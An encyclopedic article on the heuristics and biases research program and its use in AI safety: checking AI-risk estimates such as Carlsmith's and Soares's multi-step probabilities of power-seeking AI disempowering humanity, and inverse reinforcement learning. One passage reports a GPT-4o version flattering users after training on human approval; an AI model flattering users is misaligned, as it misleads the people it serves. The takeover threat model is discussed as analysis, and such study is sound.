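# The Kahneman–Tversky heuristics and biases program in AI risk and alignment

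## What Tversky and Kahneman found, and what critics dispute

The heuristics and biases program is psychological research on how people judge probabilities and make choices when they do not know what will happen. The Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began it in the early 1970s. They proposed that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly. Each heuristic also produces its own bias, a systematic rather than random error. The work reshaped parts of both psychology and economics, and Kahneman received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, six years after Tversky's death.

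People who work on AI safety use this research to check their own estimates of AI risk, a practice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the subject, argued for in a 2008 chapter. They also use it to infer what people want from their imperfect choices and to test language models for human-like errors. Psychologists have argued about the findings for decades, so anyone who uses them is relying on contested research.

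### Three shortcuts

An experiment in the program starts with a question that has a known right answer, or at least a rule, called the normative standard, that every right answer must obey. When most people err in the same direction rather than at random, the error is a clue to how they reached the answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared this to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works but makes them overestimate distances in haze. A researcher who knew only about the mistakes in haze could infer that people rely on sharpness.

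They described three such shortcuts. One is availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When asked whether a random word from an English text is more likely to start with the letter r or to have r as its third letter, most people choose the first option, although r is more common in third place. Words are easier to recall by their first letter, so "road" comes to mind sooner than "car".

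Another is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The standard is hard to dispute here, since anyone can count the members of the United Nations and a spin of a wheel carries no information about them.

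The remaining shortcut, representativeness, means judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype or mental model. Research on it produced the program's most famous result and most of the dispute with critics.

### Linda and the dice

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a description of a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of 88 students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

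That ranking breaks the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is the conjunction fallacy. Another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and their ranking was almost the same as the probability ranking (a correlation of 0.98). This is the main evidence that resemblance drove the probability judgments. Doctoral students in decision science did no better, with 85% committing the fallacy. When students saw only the two critical statements, without the other six, 85% of 142 still chose the conjunction.

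One objection is that the students may have misread "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman reworded it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher.

They then dropped the words altogether. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students picked a sequence and won $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. Two of the options were:

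- RGRRR
- GRGRRR

The second sequence is the first with a G in front, so whenever the second appears, the first does too. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of about 0.82% and the longer one about 0.55%. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one. It has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. The problem doesn't use the words "probable" or "and", so an unusual interpretation of those words can't explain the result.

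The bet is weaker evidence that people reject the conjunction rule. In interviews, few students had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for each option, 76% chose the valid argument. Training also helped when the question was simple enough. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the error rate on a two-statement version of the Linda problem fell to 36%.

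Subject expertise gave less protection. Internists who ranked a patient's possible symptoms broke the rule 91% of the time on average, and 60 of the 62 asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of professionals put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both the break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The invasion made the story better by giving the break a cause, and the estimate more than tripled even though the combined event was less likely.

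### Framing and prospect theory

The other half of the research program concerns choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. A change in answer when the same problem is worded differently is called a framing effect.

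Their explanation is prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of valuing their total wealth or the total number of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function this form:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the change from the reference point, and v(x) is how much that change matters to the person. The exponents α and β set how fast sensitivity fades as amounts grow. When they are below 1, the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The multiplier λ is the weight on a loss relative to an equal gain, and a λ above 1 means loss aversion. The median estimates, from 25 graduate students, were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With those values and equal weight on both sides of a coin toss, a person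 would want a prize of about $251 before risking $100.

People in the model also bend probabilities. They multiply each value by a decision weight w(p) in place of the stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets how strongly the weighting curve bends, and its median for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 10% chance counts as roughly 19%, and a 90% chance as roughly 71%.

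The curve alone can reproduce the framing effect in the disease problem. If we apply the exponents for money to lives and use the stated probabilities, saving 200 people for certain scores 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 scores 93, so people would choose the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain option scores −439 and the gamble −418, so people would choose the gamble. λ multiplies both loss scores equally, so the framing effect would remain even without loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory an approximate and incomplete description and said that it fits some individuals badly.

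Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) described these findings using two labels, System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. In the Linda problem, people use System 1 to answer an easier question, whether Linda seems like a feminist, and often don't use System 2 to correct that answer. The labels summarize the experiments and add no separate evidence for them. AI researchers have since borrowed the labels as an analogy for language models.

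### Gigerenzer's objections and the 1996 reply

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic, argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory (Gigerenzer 1991). Frequentist statisticians define a probability as the share of many repetitions in which something happens. For them, a single woman's job has no probability, so the students broke no rule.

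In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) also objected to how Tversky and Kahneman interpreted ordinary words. He noted that the dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible", and cited studies in which about 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. In his view, working out what a speaker means from context is intelligent, and a researcher who starts from a formula and then adds a story to it will mistake that inference for an error.

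Gigerenzer's best-known evidence concerns frequencies. When people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate drops from about 85% to 20% or less. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that similar gains on other problems occur because counts require fewer mental steps.

Gigerenzer also found the heuristics themselves too vague to test. Researchers attribute neglect of a base rate (how common an outcome is in general) to representativeness, but they can attribute too much reliance on it to anchoring. He wanted models that researchers could use to predict when a shortcut will work. His own examples are simple rules that suit their environment. A person who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that the familiar one is larger, and will often be right, because people talk more about large cities. Someone who knows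 both names cannot use the rule, so knowing less can give better answers. More than two decades later, Gigerenzer (2018) was still making this case in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, where he accused economists of seeing biases where there are none.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that people regularly make meaningful statements about single events. For example, a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would call the opposite claim a mistake. The conjunction rule follows from the fact that if A and B are both true then A is true, so it holds without numbers or a theory of probability. A person who bets on the longer dice sequence has chosen the worse bet, however they interpret "probable".

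Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that they had been the first to find that asking for frequencies reduces conjunction errors. In their 1983 health-survey problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25% made this error. They thought that counts make it easier to see that one group is part of another. If so, counts should not help when each person sees only one of the two questions.

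They tested this with 1,000 imaginary women who fit Linda's description. Among 36 Stanford students who estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. Two other groups, of 33 and 31 people, each estimated only one of these numbers. The median answer was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

Gigerenzer rejected such comparisons between groups because no single person in them has contradicted himself. That is true, but at least one group's estimates must still be far off. A person who makes a single forecast is in the same position as people in those groups, with no second question to expose the problem. Gigerenzer had the stronger argument about the vagueness of the heuristics. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness by asking people to rank resemblance.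 That is a fair answer for the Linda problem, but it doesn't show which heuristic people will use in a new problem.

### What held up

Anchoring and the framing effect have replicated well. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 published effects across 36 samples, reported in 2014 that it had reproduced both. The conjunction fallacy also replicates reliably in its original format, though how often people commit it depends on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer violations when they offered mild incentives, and fewer still when students could consult one another.

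The claim that people neglect base rates has become weaker since the original experiment. In that experiment, students read personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Their judgments were almost the same whether they had been told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. After two decades of further studies, Kahneman and Tversky summarized the evidence more cautiously, saying that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them.

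The clear failures are in social priming, the claim that a passing word or image changes what people do later without their noticing. A chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on such studies, including one in which students walked more slowly after handling words associated with old age. Many of these results did not replicate, and critics who scored the chapter's sources for replicability gave them 14 out of 100. Kahneman conceded in a blog comment that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect the effect reliably. In 1974 he and Tversky had described the same mistake among research psychologists, who trusted small samples far too much. Other researchers ran the priming studies, and the experiments on Linda, the wheel and the disease do not depend on them.

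Loss aversion is harder to settle, because the dispute is about size. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, set three analyses side by side:

| Analysis | Evidence | Weight on losses (λ) | Gain needed to offset a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 150 studies | 1.96 | $196 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 17 studies | 1.31 | $131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 | $107 |

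The last column assumes an even chance of winning or losing and ignores the curvature of the value function. The three figures are not independent measurements of one quantity. Yechiam and Zeif reused the data behind the 1.96 estimate but included only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, shown in no particular order. The loss aversion that remained was not statistically significant, so much of the effect may come from how experimenters choose and arrange their gambles. All three estimates are below the 1992 estimate of 2.25, and a model that treats 2.25 as a constant of human nature is poorly supported.

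### Who sets the standard

Even a precise value of λ would not show that anyone is making an error. Yechiam and Tarabeih call loss aversion a bias because a dollar lost and a dollar gained are objectively the same size, at least for small stakes. But a person who hates losing could reply that his aversion is a preference rather than an error.

The same difficulty affects the rest of the program to different degrees. Answers to the United Nations question are judged against a count. Answers to the disease problem are judged by whether they are consistent across two descriptions of the same outcomes, a standard most people accept once they see the descriptions together. Judging answers to the Linda problem requires both a rule of logic and an assumption about what the question meant.

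Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that sound probability judgments must fit everything else a person believes, as well as being consistent with each other. A gambler who thinks tails grows more likely after every run of heads, for example, can still hold a consistent set of probabilities. They admitted that no simple procedure can check whether judgments fit a person's other beliefs. In 1983 they proposed a more practical test, under which an answer counts as a fallacy only if most people who gave it agree, after an explanation, that they made a real conceptual error and should have known better. Gigerenzer would look instead at what the question means in context and how well the shortcut serves people in their surroundings. When an event can happen only once, or an answer expresses what somebody values, there may be no observed frequency to compare it with, so anyone who calls the answer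 biased first has to say who set the standard.

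## Checking estimates of AI risk for biased judgment

There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so anyone who estimates its probability relies on the kind of judgment that Tversky and Kahneman studied. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He noted that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and no one remembers a human extinction. He didn't expect higher stakes to make people more careful, because subjects in experiments on bias were not making mistakes on purpose. Psychologists had not yet run experiments on judgments about extinction when he wrote, so he was extrapolating from research on other topics, such as floods, birds and quiz questions.

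Yudkowsky also tried to teach people to make a habit of looking for these errors in their own thinking. He did this in essays, later known as the Sequences, on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing in 2006. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to practice spotting such errors. Many of the arguments about AI risk described below took place there or on its sister sites.

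### The size of the stakes

A risk matters in proportion to both its probability and the damage it would do, but people respond weakly to the amount of damage. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky described, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

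Kahneman and his colleagues thought that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of giving, and another researcher had suggested that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment". If either suggestion is right, people weren't stating what the birds were worth to them, and it is less clear that anyone made a mistake. Each person also saw only one of the three numbers. But a government that relied on these answers would spend about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

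The pattern extends to human deaths. In another study in the chapter, when researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times higher, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled. This fading response to larger numbers of victims is called psychic numbing. If feelings follow a logarithmic scale, as some of the experiments suggest, an increase from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more distress than an increase from 10 to 100.

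In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge human extinction, in experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% dying and everyone dying. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when told that survival would lead to a very good future.

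The prompt's effect suggests that many people had not thought about the long term when they first answered. It doesn't show that their first answer was wrong, since giving no weight to people who may never exist is a moral judgment. The check can still catch a simpler error, which is judging a risk by how alarming the scenario feels. To avoid this, an estimator can write down the probability and the number of deaths separately and multiply them.

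### Multiplying the steps

Another check is whether an estimate combines probabilities correctly. If a plan needs seven things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones went right, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or 48%. People usually guess higher, so a reassurance that depends on five conditions all holding is weaker than it sounds. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, which for seven independent 10% risks is 52%. Yudkowsky concluded that people would give too much credence to a detailed story about one catastrophe and too little to the chance of extinction from any cause.

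Multiplying probabilities can also make an estimate too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump needed to pass, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky called this an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying badly chosen probabilities.

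The exact rule for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor must be the probability of a step given that every earlier step has happened. A candidate who has passed three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of passing the fourth should be higher. The table compares Silver's numbers with hypothetical numbers that rise in this way.

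| Stage | Silver: chance of passing | Silver: running total | Illustrative: chance of passing | Illustrative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 70% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 80% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 85% | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 90% | 13% |

Some forecasts estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to it. Yudkowsky thought the main error in these forecasts was failing to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already happened. He thought even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Forecasters may also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so an author can make almost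 anything look unlikely by adding stages.

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 74%, while Silver's numbers implied 25%. The gap is a fair criticism of Silver's estimates for the last two stages, but it comes from a single forecast that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone badly. Replacing those two estimates with the market's 74% raises the original estimate only to 4.6%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable.

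He was harshest about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He also rejected the hint that he wanted a low answer. Friends had nearly persuaded him that cryonics would work, and he became more skeptical only after doing the calculation. He asked for more evidence about how well the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

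Kaufman was right to ask for a track record, and Yudkowsky offered only a few examples. But calling a number conditional doesn't make it a good conditional estimate. Another commenter pointed out that if a frozen body survived for decades, cryonics would probably have become large and successful. That would raise the odds of nearly every later step, and it is hard to make that adjustment for about 30 of them.

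The same mistake can inflate a risk. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Each yearly estimate sounds cautious, but together they imply a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's 5%

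The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI replied with his own quick figures for the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

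| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
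| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares thought that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. If an author tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the probabilities drift toward 50% and their product drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

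Carlsmith had expected this objection. His appendix contains a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he was used to the longer version by then and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also called his result a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, but he added only a percentage point or two for that. His low and high guesses for the steps produced estimates from about 0.1% to about 40%.

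Soares's own figures are a rough test of his complaint that splitting an argument into more steps lowers the estimate. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a drop far smaller than the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. On the three-step version, his estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His probability that the systems arrive in time is 1.3 times as high, and his probability that alignment is the harder path is 2.7 times as high. His probability that misaligned systems then disempower humanity is almost five times as high, so the two disagree most about whether people could contain such systems.

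On that question, Soares and Carlsmith gave reasons that others can examine. Soares doubted that the world would get a useful warning, because he expected few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He added that governments had not banned risky virus research even after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people in a failed attack, governments would ban research and coordinate intensely with each other.

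Soares also wanted estimators to write out what survival requires. In his made-up example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives survival a probability of only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this figure depends on all three being necessary, which is itself uncertain. He thought some claims really require several things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and, just afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An author should split an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and if one hidden factor drives several steps, should make that factor a separate step.

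This advice is better than a ban on multiplying probabilities, though it leaves much to the author's judgment. Carlsmith agreed that his fourth and fifth steps might be more closely linked than he had assumed in his estimates. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Wording and confidence

The wording of a question can change an estimate. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. A reader who sees only one of the dates will be misled about what researchers expect.

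Public estimates of extinction are even less stable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was a few percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples of rare events, the median was below one in a million. Tiny probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, and the examples of rare events may act as an anchor, so neither format is clearly neutral. Anyone collecting estimates can at least ask in both formats and report both answers.

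Yudkowsky warned against asking an expert for a best guess before asking for upper and lower limits, because the guess becomes an anchor and the limits end up too close to it.

The ranges people give for uncertain quantities are often far too narrow. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces. If they had been well calibrated, about 2% of the answers would have fallen outside their ranges, but 42.6% did. In another group, feedback and training cut the share of answers outside the ranges from 34% to 19%, which was still far too high. Experts can do just as badly. Seven geotechnical engineers each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it.

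Yudkowsky also criticized his own earlier forecast, which gave AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008 he considered that statement "complete gibberish".

This advice can conflict with the check on multiplied steps. Someone who has learned to distrust extreme probabilities may assign 60% or 70% to every step, but multiplying many such steps gives a very low probability, which is itself a confident estimate. Yudkowsky thought that readers of the research on overconfidence were especially likely to make this mistake. The remedy is to estimate the conclusion directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ.

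### How AI forecasts have turned out

Forecasters who are well calibrated on egg production may not be well calibrated on AI, so forecasts about AI are better evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI specialists underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

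Todd himself underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most forecasters expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

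One exception was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress that overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point.

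Written forecasts are useful because memory is unreliable. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, 76% of people given only the information a city had before a flood thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among people who knew that the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent, and telling another group to avoid hindsight made almost no difference.

Todd's record shows the direction of his errors but not their psychological cause. He blamed his misses partly on splitting the difference between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He had also failed to see that, on the curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Because the forecasts covered the same 18 months and depended on the same trend, their errors are closer to one large miss than to dozens of separate ones.

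Faster progress in capabilities also does not translate directly into a higher risk of catastrophe. It most clearly affects Carlsmith's first step. If we raise that step from 65% to 100% and leave the others unchanged, his original estimate rises from about 5% to about 8%.

### Accusations of bias

People worried about AI risk and skeptics use heuristics and biases research against each other. Worried people say that skeptics can't take an unprecedented event seriously, don't feel the difference between millions and billions of deaths, and add steps to the argument until the danger looks small. Skeptics reply that worried people are swayed by a vivid story, get their fears from films, and spend their time with others who agree. Carlsmith conceded part of this, writing that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

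Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning against using psychology to dismiss a claim without first showing that its facts are wrong. He argued that any unwelcome truth will resemble some known bias, and asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He also cited experiments in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning because they could make more arguments against evidence they disliked. Learning a list of biases could likewise give people more ways to reject such evidence.

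Yudkowsky did not always meet this standard. In the same chapter he suggested that few people act on extinction risks because each is waiting for others to react, as bystanders do when smoke enters a room. The smoke in those experiments was real, so the comparison may explain inaction if the danger is real, but it is not evidence that it is. His later attack on Kaufman was worse. He asserted that Kaufman had ignored conditional probabilities, but he did not point to any wrong number, and Kaufman denied ignoring them.

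Some skeptics dismiss people who take AI seriously as self-interested. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu disclosed his own investments and then compared claims by Zitron, a prominent skeptic, with company accounts. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Those figures are evidence against Zitron's claim whatever Luu's motives were, but they don't show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

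A dispute between Harms and the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog began with the same kind of charge. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger called the authors overconfident. He put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five stages at which things might go right:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if everything above it fails |
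|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Harms answered that the authors' confidence did not affect whether their thesis was true, and then said that the blogger was arguably more overconfident than they were. Neither accusation of overconfidence gave readers a reason to change any of the five numbers.

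They made more progress on the evidence for the second stage. The blogger had supported his 70% partly by saying that existing AI models are "nice and friendly". Harms named several that had behaved badly, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users after training on human approval. The blogger then conceded that the models had seemed safe because they "weren't agentic" (did not pursue goals on their own) more than because they were nice. If that concession lowered his probability for the second stage from 70% to 50%, his overall estimate would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

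## Inferring what people want from biased behavior

To serve people well, an AI assistant needs some record of what they want, but few people could write that down completely. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from their behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formal statement of how much an agent values each outcome or action, and the system searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. In the inverse version, the system starts with a person's behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

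The search requires an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip:

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s,b))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s chooses action a, and Q(s,a) is the total reward she can expect if she does. The sum covers every action b open to her. The constant β sets how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best one. The formula allows for random errors, but Tversky and Kahneman's subjects mostly erred in the same direction.

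### A refused bet

Suppose a woman turns down a coin toss that would win her $15 or lose her $10. On average the bet is worth $2.50 to her. If she cared only about money and β were 1 per dollar, the formula gives her an 8% chance of refusing, so a single refusal could be a slip. If she refuses every time, an observer needs another explanation, and two fit equally well:

- She wants money and misjudges a good bet. Her reward function counts dollars, but when she decides, she gives losses 2.25 times their proper weight.
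- Losing $10 really is as bad for her as winning $22.50 is good. The factor of 2.25 belongs to her reward function, and she decides without error.

In both cases, she values the bet at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −3.75 and refuses it. She would also make the same choice in both cases on every other bet, so watching her for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Yet an assistant that manages her money should accept such bets if her extra weight on losses is a mistake, and decline them if it reflects what she wants. Psychologists dispute the size of loss aversion, but with any weight above 1.5 she would still refuse this bet, and the reason would be just as ambiguous.

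### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a planner–reward pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is the process, rational or biased, that turns R into behavior. A pair fits the person when p(R) = π, where π is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. They assumed the observer knows π perfectly, so no further observation could help.

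Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any behavior, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behavior whatever reward function it receives. Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function therefore fit anyone's behavior perfectly, including that of the woman who refuses the bet.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
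|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behavior regardless of reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and refuses for no reason |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She values refusing for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates refusing and always does what she hates most |

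Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a reversed pair (−p, −R), where −R is the reward function with its sign flipped and −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The two sign changes cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. An assistant that adopted the reversed pair would predict her behavior perfectly but work to lose her money.

The cost of guessing wrong is called regret, the gap between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the assistant's policy q earns:

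Reg(q, R) = V*(R) − V(q, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed a bound on it from Everitt and colleagues. For every policy q,

max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)

Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out. Suppose that one of two actions is worth +1 and the other −1, and the assistant has no information about which is which. Choosing the wrong action gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, which is half of the worst case, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower average.

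When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits already contains the behavior, since applying p to R yields π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so their programs are at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs. A preference for short programs therefore can't rule out any of these pairs.

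What "slightly" means depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, 0 could stand for the sensible pair while every other pair required a very long program. The theorems therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions add at most some constant c to the length, and Armstrong and Mindermann left how small c should be to intuition. This gap is smaller than it looks, because programmers can write the conversions in a few lines of any familiar language, and someone who picks a language because the sensible pair is short in it has already decided which pair is sensible.

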